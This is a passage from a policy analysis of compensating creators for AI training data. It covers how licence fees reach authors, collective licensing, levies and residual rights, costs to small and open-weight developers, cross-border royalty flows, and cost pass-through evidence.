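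Even with good data, someone would have to estimate what the novelist would have earned without AI. Her sales might have fallen because her last book was worse, or because readers were spending more time on video games. If several chatbots reduced her sales, a court would also need to divide the damages among their developers. A collective body could investigate many claims together, or the law could make developers pay for the experts, but either would add costs.

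US courts also disagree about whether this kind of loss should count. Legal Theory Blog's *Yoo on Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI* (2026) describes a theory, raised in *Kadrey v. Meta* and by the US Copyright Office, that AI output could harm authors by competing with their books even if it doesn't resemble them. The court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* rejected such general competition as a copyright injury. Gans's measure appears to include losses from such competition, since it compares an author's profits with what they would have been without the AI.

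His plan would need new legislation, but he has also submitted a brief in the lawsuits against OpenAI by the *New York Times*, the Authors Guild and others, arguing that courts could use his approach to assess market harm under fair use. Brinsa worries that only half of the plan could succeed, with courts deciding that training is fair use and Congress never creating the right to compensation. Authors would then lose their claim over training without gaining any protection against lost income.

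## How much of the money reaches creators

A publisher can collect licence fees without its authors receiving any of the money. A creator's share depends on the cost of collecting the fees, her agreement with the rightsholder, any advance she has yet to earn back, and how a shared fund is divided among many works.

### Following one dollar

*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) reports that HarperCollins licensed books for AI training at $5,000 a title and split the fee equally with each book's author. Most trade authors get the same 50% share by default in the Anthropic settlement. Journalists at the French newspaper *Le Monde* get 25% of its AI revenue, a share they won through their union.

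A collecting society deducts its costs before it pays anyone. Peukert sets them at 10% in his model. ASCAP, an American society for songwriters and music publishers, has long said that it pays out about 90 cents of every dollar, so his assumption is reasonable for an established society. A new society that has to trace the owners of millions of web pages could have much higher costs.

The law can also set the split. When digital radio services in the United States play recordings under a statutory licence, half the royalty goes to the owner of the recording, usually a record label. Featured performers get 45%, and session musicians and backing singers share 5%. SoundExchange, which collects the money, pays featured performers directly.

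VG Wort, the German collecting society for writers and publishers, used to give publishers a fixed share of the money it collected for uses such as private copying. An author sued, and in 2016 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that VG Wort could not give publishers a fixed share of money that belonged to authors. A 2021 law let publishers receive a share again, but it gives authors at least two thirds of such income unless the society adopts another rule.

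The table applies these splits to one dollar of AI licence fees, with collection costs of 10% whenever a society is involved. A publisher that negotiates for itself pays its own costs out of its share.

| Arrangement | Collection costs | Rightsholder | Creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's deal with no share for creators | none | $1.00 | none |
| *Le Monde*'s split | none | $0.75 | $0.25 |
| HarperCollins' split | none | $0.50 | $0.50 |
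| Society using the US digital radio split | $0.10 | $0.45 | $0.45 |
| Society using the German default | $0.10 | $0.30 | $0.60 |

The last column can still overstate what a creator receives in cash. An advance is a payment against future royalties, and the publisher keeps those royalties until they cover it. Suppose an author has $8,000 of her advance left to earn back when her publisher licenses the book for $5,000. If her contract counts her $2,500 share towards the advance, she gets no money now, and the balance falls to $5,500.

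Whether she ever gets the $2,500 depends on later sales. If the book earns another $10,000 in royalties, she receives $4,500 instead of the $2,000 she would have had without the licence, so she eventually gets the full amount. If it earns only $3,000, the book never earns back the advance, and the publisher keeps her half of the licence fee as well as its own. Most of the fee can therefore stay with the publisher even under a contract that entitles the author to 50%.

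### What AI deals pay creators

Of the 73 publicly disclosed data deals that Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, only six mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the material. The amount was not public for 57 of the 73 deals.

The sums that were found look even more lopsided. Fifteen deals without a revenue share were worth at least $677.3 million in total. A figure was found for only one of the six deals with a revenue share, and it was $2,500.

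That comparison exaggerates the gap. The $2,500 equals an author's half of the HarperCollins fee for one book, so it may be a price per title rather than the value of a whole deal. A deal whose public terms don't mention creators may also pay them under a private contract. But anyone who claims that the money reaches creators should have to show it, and the public record contains very little evidence that it does.

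Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found a higher proportion among large deals. Seven of the 24 they examined paid the original creators. The other 17 paid only intermediaries, including News Corp, the academic publisher Wiley and the discussion site Reddit. Both counts are also incomplete, because *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* puts the number of licensing deals between rightsholders and AI companies at about 280 by April 2026.

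Reddit is the clearest case of an aggregator keeping the licensing money. Jia and colleagues value its data licences up to early 2024 at $203 million, and the volunteers who wrote the posts were paid nothing. The volunteers had accepted terms of service that let Reddit use their writing, in most cases long before anyone thought of selling it to AI developers.

News Corp's journalists already receive a salary for the articles the company licensed to OpenAI, and they have no automatic claim to a share of the licensing money. They may benefit if the money saves their jobs. The part paid in OpenAI credits would also be hard to divide among a newsroom.

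How much creators receive also depends on the form of payment. Jia and colleagues found that news deals were often lump-sum buyouts, and that the public terms showed no sign of extra payments to creators when a developer retrains a model or earns more from it. Only three of the 73 deals had recurring payments. A creator with a share of a fixed fee gets no more if the model becomes far more valuable than expected.

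Stock-image platforms have gone further than most news publishers in sharing licensing money with creators. Shutterstock's Contributor Fund pays photographers and illustrators in proportion to how much of their work is in the datasets that the company licenses for AI training. Jia and colleagues describe several Shutterstock licences in 2023 and 2024 as worth eight figures each. But a photographer who sees only her own payment can't work out what percentage of those fees reached contributors.

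### Dividing a fund among many works

A levy or blanket licence produces one large sum, which somebody has to divide among the works. Collecting societies often do this pro rata, or in proportion to use, so a song that radio stations play twice as often earns twice as much.

Suppose a collecting society has $1 million to divide among 10,000 books. The second most popular book has half as many readers as the first, the third has a third as many, and so on down the list. Dividing the money in proportion to readership gives the top book about $102,000 and the hundredth about $1,000. The book in the middle of the list gets $20, compared with $100 under an equal split. The top 100 books take 53% of the money, while the 5,000 least popular share 7%, or about $14 each.

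Readers value popular books more, which is a good reason to pay more for them, but this reason is weaker when the books are used to train AI. A developer may use each book once, however many people bought it, and an obscure manual might improve a model more than another copy of a bestseller's plot would. A collecting society that divides AI money by sales or airplay, because it already has those figures, would be paying creators for their success in a different market.

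A rule like Shutterstock's, which pays creators by how much of their material is in a dataset, gives an illustrator with 10,000 quick drawings 100 times as much as one with 100 careful paintings. It also encourages people to upload as much as they can, including pictures they made with AI.

Either rule needs information that creators don't have. Kochetkov notes that authors generally can't find out whether a developer trained on their work, because developers and data intermediaries hold the evidence. He examined 40 laws, court rulings and policy documents and found none that generally requires developers to credit authors whose works they train on. Without records from developers, a collecting society can only guess which works to pay for.

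The sums per person may be small under any rule. In the earlier example, a 1.5% levy on Anthropic's European revenue raised $153 million a year. If 10% went to costs and creators received two thirds of the rest, they would get about $92 million, or $92 each for a million people sharing it equally. Levies on a dozen developers of the same size would bring that to about $1,100 each, a noticeable addition to a freelance illustrator's income but not enough to live on.

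Small payments also raise the cost of distribution. If a society has to spend $15 to find an author and confirm that she owns her rights, paying her $14 makes no financial sense. This gives societies a reason to set minimum payments, and the money they don't pay out usually goes to members who are easier to find.

### What aggregators contribute

Publishers and collecting societies have a good answer to much of this, which is that most creators would have no licence fee to share without them. If a novel is worth $50 to a developer, but finding the author and agreeing on terms costs $200, the developer won't make an offer. Now suppose a society licenses 10,000 such novels in a single contract for $500,000, keeps 20% for its costs and splits the rest equally between publishers and authors. Each author gets $20 of the $50 the developer paid for her novel, when she would have got nothing alone.

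Oderinwale and Kazlauskas criticize how little creators receive, but they agree that creators are excluded largely because a single creator has too little to offer to meet AI companies' minimum thresholds.

Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, defend collective licensing from the creator's point of view. They argue that creators can't in practice stop others from using a published work, and that most rightsholders want their material used anyway but need a way to be paid for uses they could never negotiate one by one. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells collective licences, published the paper and so has an interest in its conclusion, but the problem the paper describes is real.

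This justifies paying aggregators for the work of aggregating, but it doesn't justify any particular share. If a society can run the licence for 10 cents on the dollar, a publisher that takes the next 45 cents has to defend that share on other grounds. Publishers usually argue that they use the money to pay for new books and journalism.

### Does the publisher's share come back to authors?

How much of the licence money reaches authors depends on how hard publishers compete for them. Suppose a new novel will bring in $30,000 after all costs except the author's pay, and another $5,000 from AI licences. If several publishers want the book, they will bid up to $35,000. A publisher that keeps the whole licence fee can offer an advance of $35,000. One that gives the author half the fee can offer an advance of $32,500, and her $2,500 share of the fee brings her to the same total.

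Now suppose only one publisher is interested and the author would accept $10,000. The publisher can pay her that amount and keep the entire $5,000 fee. If its standard contract promises her half of the fee, it can lower her advance to $7,500, so she still receives $10,000 in total. In both cases, her total depends on whether she has another offer, not on the written split.

This is the same distinction between legal and economic incidence that applies to developers and their customers. It also means the publishers' argument holds best for the authors who least need help. A bestselling novelist whose agent can run an auction will probably recover most of the AI licensing money through her advance, but a first-time poet won't.

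The publisher can no longer adjust the advance on a book already under contract, so if a 2010 novel earns a $5,000 licence fee and the author has no right to a share, she gets nothing. The fee might help a publisher that is short of cash to commission something new. For other publishers, it is a windfall that doesn't make the next manuscript any more profitable. Today's training sets consist of existing works, so much of the early money from a licensing mandate would be fees for works already under contract.

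Creators in the EU can already ask for more when their original pay is disproportionately low, but they rarely do. *Author remuneration in the streaming age* (Senftleben and Izyumenko, 2025) cites a survey in which only 4.1% of performers and musicians had used this right to seek more money from music streaming. Of those who tried, 36.4% succeeded, or about 1.5% of everyone surveyed. Many creators fear that a producer who loses such a dispute will never hire them again. Almost two thirds of those signed to labels also said they lacked clear information about what their work had earned.

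None of this evidence measures how AI deals affect the advances publishers pay, and publishers rarely disclose enough to check. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that creators automatically share in extra revenue. Where they have received a share, as at *Le Monde*, someone had the bargaining power to insist on it.

### The Amsterdam paper and the levy

Elena Izyumenko, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, looks at the same problem through human rights. Rijo describes her October 2026 paper, *A Human Right to AI Remuneration?*, as a response to the European Parliament's claim that AI companies' copyright violations breach creators' fundamental rights. She objects that the copyright often belongs to a company rather than to the person who holds the human right. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects people's interests in works they authored.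 A label that bought the rights to a song isn't its author, so paying the label doesn't by itself satisfy the songwriter's right.

She considers two remedies, a general levy on AI to support culture and a legal right to payment that stays with each creator, and finds a weakness in each.

A levy can bypass publishers. Martin Senftleben's *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023) proposes one on AI output. The money would go through collecting societies to social and cultural funds that improve authors' living and working conditions. *Remuneration for AI Training*, a chapter about journalism, extends the idea to media companies that use generative AI. A newspaper that replaced reporters with a chatbot would then also have to pay, and a collecting society could pass the money directly to individual journalists.

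But such a fund, like the one Mistral proposed, doesn't have to pay the people whose works developers used. Grants may be a sensible way to support culture, though it would be odd to call them payment for a novelist's books.

A fund's rules can also give rightsholders a share of the money. The Dutch Council for Culture, which advises the government, proposed a "content levy" in June 2026. *AI firms should pay artists for their work, culture advisers say* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that collecting societies would distribute it to creators and the cultural sector, a phrase broad enough to include publishers. India's plan is more explicit. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* points out that it would pay registered rightsholders through collective bodies, so a writer who had sold her copyright could depend on her publisher for a share.

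The law professor Christophe Geiger proposes that the law send payments for commercial AI training directly to authors. Infojustice, summarising his proposal, notes that similar European schemes sometimes split the money equally between authors and producers, leaving authors with half.

The amount creators receive also depends on how much money comes in. They get more from a quarter of a $100 million fund than from half of a $10 million one. GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, uses works only with a licence. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* observes that this kind of scheme can draw only on the revenue of developers who agree to take part, while a legal right to remuneration also covers those who refuse.

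### Rights that creators can't sign away

The second remedy is a residual right, a claim to payment that a creator keeps after she has sold her copyright. She can't waive or transfer it, and usually only a collecting society can exercise it for her. If a musician sold all her other rights to a label, for example, the streaming service would still owe her payment directly. Open Future's plan would apply the same principle to AI training.

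Spain has had a residual right for video on demand for years, Belgium introduced one in 2022 for music and video streaming, and Germany has a narrower one for platforms such as YouTube. But Senftleben and Izyumenko found no systematic study of whether these rights raise creators' incomes. Spanish collecting societies report large sums from streaming but don't say how much of that comes from residual rights.

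The most likely problem is that labels will offer creators less, as in the example of the single publisher. If a label knows that the streaming service will pay a musician $2,500 directly, it can offer her $2,500 less. Senftleben and Izyumenko say this has reportedly begun in Spain, where producers and platforms take the residual payment into account when they negotiate royalties. The companies challenging the Belgian law predict the same effect, but its defenders call a fall in creators' income highly unlikely.

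Both sides may be right about different creators. A label can cut a star's $100,000 advance by $2,500, but it can't take $2,500 from a session singer who gets a flat $300, or from a photographer who gets only exposure. It also can't easily reopen contracts it signed ten years ago. A residual right should therefore do most for creators with the weakest contracts and for creators of existing works. Competition among publishers benefits nearly the opposite group. Creators also seem to like the regular payments, according to Senftleben and Izyumenko, although the evidence is anecdotal.

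The Belgian law, under which streaming services would pay musicians directly, is now before the EU's Court of Justice. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech fights Belgium's creator-pay law at EU court*, reported in July that Google, Meta, Spotify and Sony had argued that the law goes further than the 2019 copyright directive intended. Universal Music and Warner Music are also challenging it, while their music publishing businesses are suing Anthropic for using songs without payment.

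In his opinion of 19 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar says he thinks EU law allows a country to separate the right to authorise a use from the right to be paid for it (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026). He objects to some of the detailed Belgian rules, particularly because they restrict the freedom to provide services across borders, and says rightsholders must remain able to authorise a use free of charge.

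That last condition protects people who want to share their work, such as academics and open-source programmers. But if a label can refuse to sign a new artist unless she authorises free use of her work, the right may protect her no better than one she could waive. The judges have not yet ruled, and the case is about streaming, but their ruling will show European legislators how far they can go in writing a similar right for AI training.

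### Direct payment and limits on costs

Direct payment solves a narrower problem by preventing the publisher from counting the money towards an author's advance. The author with $8,000 left to earn back would get her $2,500 in cash if a society paid her directly. The law would also have to stop the publisher from requiring her to hand the money over, so direct payment works best with a right to the money that she can't sign away.

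Limiting a collecting society's costs usually gives creators less extra money than raising their share of what remains after costs. If that remainder is split equally, cutting costs from 10% to 5% gives creators another 2.5 cents of each dollar collected. Keeping costs at 10% and raising the creators' share from half to two thirds gives them another 15 cents. A limit on costs helps more when a society is badly run. With an equal split, cutting costs from 30% to 10% gives creators another 10 cents.

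EU law already limits a collecting society's management fees to its justified and documented costs, but it sets no percentage. A strict percentage cap could hurt the creators who are hardest to find, since the cheapest way for a society to meet it is to pay the famous ones and stop looking for the rest. Limiting total costs and requiring societies to publish how much money remains unpaid, and to how many people, would make it easier to see when they have stopped looking.

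## How the burden differs among developers, users and countries

A large developer can easily absorb a licensing bill that would put a small one out of business. Suppose a law requires permission for every work, and a usable set of licences costs $20 million a year, including the staff who negotiate them. That is $2 a year per subscriber for a developer with 10 million subscribers, but $200 for one with 100,000, which takes in $240 a year from each subscriber if it charges $20 a month.

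The small developer can't add $200 to its price, because its customers would switch to the large one, so its owners have to cover the bill or give up. If each subscriber brings in $120 a year more than it costs to serve her, and the developer has $12 million a year in other fixed costs, it breaks even at 100,000 subscribers without the licences and at about 267,000 with them. Some investors who would have funded the company until it reached 100,000 subscribers won't fund it until it reaches 267,000.

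### Early and exclusive deals

Peukert argues in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that only a few AI companies can afford the specialists and capital that large content agreements require. He adds that one long contract can tie up decades of news reporting or scientific literature. Even when a deal isn't formally exclusive, volume discounts or early access can leave rivals with worse terms.

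A large developer may also pay for exclusivity just to keep a rival out. Suppose a news archive would let a start-up earn $8 million a year, and competition from the start-up would cost the large developer $20 million a year in profit. The start-up can't offer more than $8 million, so the large developer can outbid it with $9 million. The publisher gains, but users lose the cheaper or better service that the start-up would have sold them. Peukert expects publishers to lose eventually too, because fewer AI companies would be left to bid for their archives.

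The legal scholar Kristelia García calls the result a "data moat" and gives OpenAI's reported $250 million agreement with News Corp as an example. She describes these deals as exclusive, but at least one of her examples isn't, since Reddit has sold access to both OpenAI and Google. A start-up that can't afford $250 million couldn't match the News Corp deal whether or not it was exclusive, but a non-exclusive deal leaves the publisher free to offer the start-up a smaller licence.

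García would allow exclusive deals for a limited time, perhaps six months, after which any developer could license the same material at a rate set by law. She would make that rate a little worse for the parties than a normal negotiated price, to encourage them to reach their own agreements. A six-month wait matters little for an archive of old novels, but news could lose most of its value in that time. A large developer could also sign a new exclusive deal for the next six months' articles unless the law prevented it.

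Matthew Sag, a law professor, doubts that deals like these could supply enough text for a leading language model. He calculates that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3. Few owners control collections large enough to be worth negotiating over, so the deals are little evidence of whether a developer could license everything else.

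If Sag is right, a law requiring permission for everything would hurt large developers as well. They could still buy the best archives and pay lawyers to handle the rest, while a small developer would have to rely on free material. Some of that material is also becoming unavailable. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) write in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* that publishers are blocking AI companies' crawlers, and that the most valuable content is the most likely to be withheld.

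### What small developers report

For *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026) interviewed people at European projects that build open models or collect data for them. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that covers the EU's official languages, has no budget for licences or even for its own web crawling. Poland's PLLUM licensed some high-quality text, but it needed a dedicated team to approach publishers, and the licensed text was a small share of its training data. Slovenia's GAMS took two years to reach an agreement with the national library over works still in copyright.

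The study covers only eight interviews, and Tarkowski works for Open Future, which wants a levy to replace individual licensing. Still, one would expect staff costs and long negotiations from the arithmetic above. Complying with existing law is also expensive for these projects. One interviewee said that filtering out works whose owners had opted out in ordinary prose would use a significant part of the project's computing budget.

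Small developers have some advantages, although García thinks start-ups can rarely offer publishers the kind of AI tools that OpenAI can. The Slovenian Press Agency gave GAMS its material in exchange for technical support, and some Slovenian publishers thought taking part would improve their public image. A foreign company with a global chatbot might not get such generous terms.

CEPA's *Europe's copyright trap stalls AI ambitions* argues that large companies can absorb the cost of European rules, while start-ups such as Mistral depend on being able to mine text without negotiating for it. Mistral has offered to pay a levy in return for legal protection, which fits this argument because it suggests that the company fears negotiations and lawsuits more than the payment.

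### Paying in proportion to sales

A revenue royalty removes most of the disadvantage of being small. The small developer that needed 267,000 subscribers to break even with a $20 million licensing bill would need about 103,000 if it paid 1.5% of its revenue instead. Peukert favours a statutory licence partly for this reason, since every developer could train on the same works and larger companies would pay a larger share of the total.

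For a small developer, paying a collecting body a levy on sales is far easier than dealing with thousands of contracts. Sag objects that such a body would work "more like a tax" than like the societies that license music, because nobody can trace which works influenced a language model's answers. That is a fair criticism of how the body would pay creators.

The same rate can still take very different shares of two companies' profits. If each has €10 million of revenue, each owes €150,000. Unless they can raise their prices, that takes less than 4% of a €4 million profit but 75% of a €200,000 profit. Young companies often have thin margins or none.

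Small companies would also bear the cost of filing. A company with €500,000 in revenue would owe €7,500, and its accountant might charge more than that to calculate the amount. Exempting the first €10 million of every company's revenue would solve this problem. A company with €12 million would then pay 1.5% of only €2 million, or €30,000. If companies instead lost the whole exemption above €10 million, crossing that threshold would cost them €150,000, and some would try hard to stay below it.

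A revenue royalty could favour some of the largest companies if the law defines revenue carelessly. A start-up that sells only a chatbot would have to count all its revenue. A company that adds AI to its office software and raises the price of the whole package by $3 could argue that only $1 of the increase was for the AI. Open Future lists how to measure "deemed model access" among the unsettled questions in its plan.

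A levy also wouldn't give developers access to paywalled archives. According to Sag, OpenAI's agreements with News Corp and Axel Springer are mainly payment for access to paywalled articles and the right to show summaries of them. Open Future would leave such content to private licensing, so a well-funded developer could keep its advantage in access.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer may earn nothing directly from this, so it would have to pay a $20 million licensing bill with money from a grant, a donor or another part of its business. A per-query fee would be nearly impossible to collect, because nobody can count the queries on other people's computers.

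Once a developer makes a model's weights public, it can't recall them, so a licence that expires after a year is of little use. A publisher that agrees to open release in effect agrees to every later use of the model, including by companies it would have charged, so it is likely to ask for more money or refuse.

If the royalty is charged on the developer's revenue, a developer that earns nothing from a free model owes nothing. But another company could sell access to that model and owe nothing either, so Open Future proposes charging whoever sells access. At a rate of 1.5%, a hosting company that sells €10 million of access to an open-weight model would owe €150,000, and its customers would bear some of that.

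A bank with its own servers could download the same model and pay no levy, because it isn't buying access from anyone. A small law firm that buys access by the token would pay part of the levy through the price it pays. Hosting companies could also try to relabel their sales, offering the model for free and charging €10 million for computer rental. Open Future acknowledges that it hasn't decided where to draw the line for open models.

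GPT-NL shows another way to avoid a large bill before a model has earned anything. The Dutch publishers that supplied its licensed text received no money upfront and will share 50% of its licence revenue. This protects the developer but moves the risk of failure to the publishers. Wolters Kluwer points out that GPT-NL has performed poorly on benchmarks so far, and that half of its revenue may be very little. The arrangement also required making the model less open. Researchers can use it for free, but commercial users must pay.

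### What free users could lose

A 1.5% increase leaves a price of zero unchanged, but a developer can still choose how many free queries to allow. Suppose a free user's first query each month brings in 2 cents, from advertising and the chance that she will subscribe later, and each further query brings in 0.01 cents less than the one before. If a query costs 1 cent to answer, the developer maximizes its profit by allowing her 100 a month.

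A licence fee of 0.1 cents per query would raise the developer's cost per query from 1 cent to 1.1 cents, and the developer would cut a free user's allowance from 100 queries to 90. A 1.5% royalty on the revenue from that user would cut the allowance only to 99, and a lump-sum fee wouldn't change it. The user pays nothing in any of these cases, so an economist who looked only at prices would conclude that none of the fee was passed on, even where the user lost a tenth of her queries.

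The developer could also give her a weaker model. If a better one costs 1 cent more per query and brings in 1.01 cents more, it is just worth offering. A 1.5% royalty reduces the extra revenue to 0.995 cents, which is less than the extra cost, so the developer goes back to the weaker model. Most choices aren't this close, so a small royalty usually wouldn't change which model she gets.

Developers are most likely to add more advertising under a per-query fee. The fee reduces what they earn from each query, so they lose less if advertisements drive a few users away. A royalty on all revenue has the same effect, but much more weakly. A royalty on subscriptions alone gives developers a new reason to prefer advertising. Suppose a user would bring in $8 a month as a subscriber or $7.90 from advertisements. Without a royalty, the developer earns slightly more from the subscription. A 1.5% royalty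 on subscriptions reduces the $8 to $7.88, so the developer earns more from advertisements.

Advertisers could gain or lose from the royalty. They usually bid against each other for space, so a developer can't simply add the royalty to their bills. If the developer shows more advertisements per query, space becomes cheaper. If it cuts users' free allowances by a tenth, there is less space to bid for and the price rises.

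Thyagarajan reports that the court in the Delhi case between ANI and OpenAI refused to issue an injunction partly because of the effect on millions of Indian ChatGPT users, many of whom don't pay. An injunction against the service would threaten those users much more than a licence fee would.

### Rich and poor users

A cost is regressive if it takes a larger share of income from poorer people. A 30-cent increase in a monthly subscription looks regressive at first, because it adds up to $3.60 a year, which is 0.018% of a $20,000 income but 0.0036% of a $100,000 income.

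That comparison includes only subscribers. Suppose one in 20 of the poorer households and half of the richer ones subscribe. The average cost is then 18 cents for a poorer household and $1.80 for a richer one. On average, the richer households pay twice as large a share of their income, although poorer subscribers still pay a larger share than richer subscribers.

These subscription rates are invented, and household subscriptions may not be the main source of revenue. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, many of them businesses. If a software company spends $100,000 a month on tokens and its supplier passes on a 1.5% royalty in full, the company pays $1,500 more each month. It may recover some of that from its own customers, including people who have never used a chatbot.

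The price rise from licensing would be far from general. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of possible reforms, reports that 25% of UK firms had adopted some form of AI by January 2026, up from 16% a year earlier. A general price rise tends to be regressive, because poorer households spend a larger share of their income. Whether they would pay more than their share here depends on how much they buy from firms that use AI.

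Limits on free use are more clearly regressive. A consultant who reaches her monthly limit can pay $20 for a subscription, but a student who can't afford one has to wait until the next month. The student's loss doesn't appear in measures of household spending, and it could be larger than the few dollars a year that a subscriber pays.

### Royalties that cross borders

Most of the largest AI developers are American, so a European royalty could transfer money from American companies to European creators. But it could also transfer money from European users to American publishers, depending on how much of the royalty those users bear and how much of the fund stays in Europe.

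For each euro that developers pay in royalties, a country's net gain is:

net gain = s(1 − a) − u

In the formula, u is the share of the royalty that local users bear through higher prices, a is the share spent on collection, and s is the share of the remainder that local creators and rightsholders receive. The formula assumes that the developers' owners all live abroad. It leaves out any new work that the payments encourage and the loss to users who stop using AI.

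With collection costs of 10%, a country breaks even at these values:

| Share of the royalty that local users bear | Share of payouts that must stay in the country |
|---|---|
| 17% (the single developer in the earlier example) | 19% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 99% (Peukert's calibration) | 110%, which is impossible |

If users bear almost the whole royalty, the country still loses the cost of collecting it, even if no payment goes abroad. Peukert still expects European users to gain, but only because he thinks the royalty would lead to new works that make AI more useful to them.

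Small language communities would find it hardest to keep the money at home. GAMS, for example, is a base model trained mostly on English and then further on Slovene. If 90% of the text in a model is English and a fund pays by volume, most of the money Slovenian users contribute will go abroad.

A government can't simply reserve the payments for its own authors. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, generally requires countries to give foreign authors the same rights as their own. A government has more freedom to favor local authors if its fund makes grants for new local work than if it pays copyright claims. Mistral's plan for a European content fund would therefore probably keep more of the money in Europe than Open Future's plan, which gives creators a legal claim to payment. India's proposal would pay rightsholders who register there, which a large American publisher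 can easily do but a Kenyan blogger probably won't.

### Training somewhere else

Copyright law is territorial, so a country's rules on copying generally apply to copying that happens there. A developer can train its model in a country with looser rules and then sell access elsewhere. The UK government says it knows of no leading general-purpose model trained in British data centres, although people in Britain help to develop such models.

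A fee on local training is easy to avoid. Suppose a British start-up has to pay £2 million in licence fees to train in London, while an American rival trains the same kind of model in Texas without paying any. The two sell to the same customers, so the start-up can't raise its price to cover the fee. Either its owners lose £2 million, or it moves its training abroad and British creators get nothing.

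Biga argues that strict rules on training would drive companies to more permissive countries. This is a serious objection to a law requiring permission for copying inside the EU, but a much weaker one to a levy on European sales. A company would owe the levy wherever it had trained its models, and could avoid it only by giving up its European customers.

One option the UK government assessed would require licences for training data, including for imported models. The government warns that developers might delay releasing their best models in Britain, or leave altogether, if licensing cost too much relative to what they could earn there. It doesn't estimate how likely this is.

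The form of the payment also affects whether a developer stays in a country. Suppose a developer takes in £500 million a year from British customers and keeps £200 million after the cost of serving them. A 1.5% levy on that revenue would cost it £7.5 million a year, so it would stay. If it had to spend £300 million licensing its training data before it could sell in Britain, it would leave.

A flat licence fee is easier to set too high for a small country, as it is for a small developer, because there is less revenue to cover it. A developer that earns £2 million a year in Slovenia won't buy a £5 million national licence there, though it might readily pay that much in Germany. Charging a percentage of sales avoids this problem, as does a single payment that covers the whole EU.

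### Keeping local languages in the training data

Peukert thinks a statutory licence would help European users by keeping European works in the data that foreign developers train on. Private deals tend to favour large publishers, so he worries that languages with little commercial content will be underrepresented. Users in Ljubljana could then pay as much for a chatbot as users in London but find it much less useful.

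OpenEuroLLM is already short of text. For every language except English, French, Italian, Spanish and German, it needed another 100 billion words, which it got by machine-translating a mostly scraped dataset. Drabczyk and Tarkowski's interviewees say opt-outs disproportionately harm smaller languages such as Slovenian, Polish and Dutch. One said the project was "basically doomed for a long time" because it couldn't get enough national data.

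Biga shares this concern but recommends the opposite policy on payment in a Meta-funded study for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. Biga argues that legal restrictions make building digital archives of local knowledge risky or impossible, and that countries with such restrictions lose the chance to develop models that reflect their culture.

Biga defends the EU's opt-out rather than unrestricted access. In the study's central scenario, the opt-out preserves €942 billion of potential additional EU GDP by 2035 compared with a regime that requires permission. A law with no restrictions would add another €258 billion. Neither figure measures the effect of a statutory licence.

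Collecting societies dispute this kind of estimate. Copyright Agency's *New UK report finds tech companies’ economic modelling defective* (2026) summarises the criticism that three other studies wrongly treat copyright as the main limit on AI growth and overlook skills, computing capacity and energy. Copyright Agency, an Australian society, earns its income from licences, so it has an interest in the dispute. But the same criticism applies to Biga's figures, because freer access to text won't produce €942 billion if Europe lacks data centres.

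The two sides disagree less about local languages than their policies suggest. An opt-out lets a Slovenian publisher remove its archive from training, and a permission rule excludes the archive by default. The archive stays available under either a statutory licence or free use without an opt-out, as long as it isn't behind a paywall. The choice between those two depends on whether payment would bring in new work.

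Changing copyright law won't be enough to make some of the most useful text usable for training. Interviewees told Drabczyk and Tarkowski that library collections contain excellent language but often need a lot of technical work before anyone can train a model on them. The Slovenian library agreed to open its digitised collection on condition that it receives the finished datasets and can offer them to other research projects, so the next Slovenian developer won't have to pay for the same work again.

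## Whether firms with few rivals pass their costs on

Under Peukert's formula, developers pass almost all of a revenue royalty on to users through higher prices, while a monopolist facing straight-line demand might pass on only a sixth of it. The two results depend on different assumptions about demand, and nobody has tested either on AI. Economists have measured pass-through in other industries, including some where a few firms make most of the sales. Firms there usually pass on most of a cost they all face, though it can take them a long time.

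### Cement and other manufacturing

Cement is heavy and expensive to move, so most builders can choose among only a few plants. Kilns also burn a lot of fuel, so economists can study how cement prices change as fuel costs rise and fall. Miller, Osborne and Sheu (2014) did so in *Pass-Through in a Concentrated Industry*, using nearly 40 years of data. They had prices only for whole regions, so they used a model of how competing plants respond to one another to separate the effect of a cost increase at one plant from the effect of an increase at every plant.

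When costs rose across the industry, plants passed on the full increase, however much competition they faced. When only one plant's costs rose, it passed on part of the increase, and less where it had more competition. A law that charges every AI developer should therefore raise prices more than a law that charges only some of them.

*Pass‐through in a concentrated industry*, published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2017, uses 30 years of data and reports that cement prices rose by more than fuel costs did, which can happen when demand is strongly curved. The paper also calculates that producers would bear only about 11% of the burden of a carbon-pricing scheme, and that a government could make up their loss with 16% of the revenue. This calculation relies on other researchers' estimates of how hard cement firms compete, so it is less direct than the evidence on prices.

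Cement may be an extreme case. In *Energy Cost Pass-Through in US Manufacturing*, Ganapati, Shapiro and Walker (2020) studied how firms in six industries respond when energy prices change their costs (Tax Foundation, *New Research on the Impact of Energy Taxes*, 2020). On average, firms passed on 70 cents of each added dollar of cost in the short to medium run.

Ganapati and colleagues also estimate how much of the cost of an energy tax falls on consumers. Under perfect competition with complete pass-through, consumers would bear all of it. Allowing for incomplete pass-through and market power makes their estimated share 25 to 75% smaller, depending on the industry. The method also accounts for factories using less energy when its price rises, much as an AI developer might train on fewer works if it had to pay for each one.

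### Coffee, and the difference between cents and percentages

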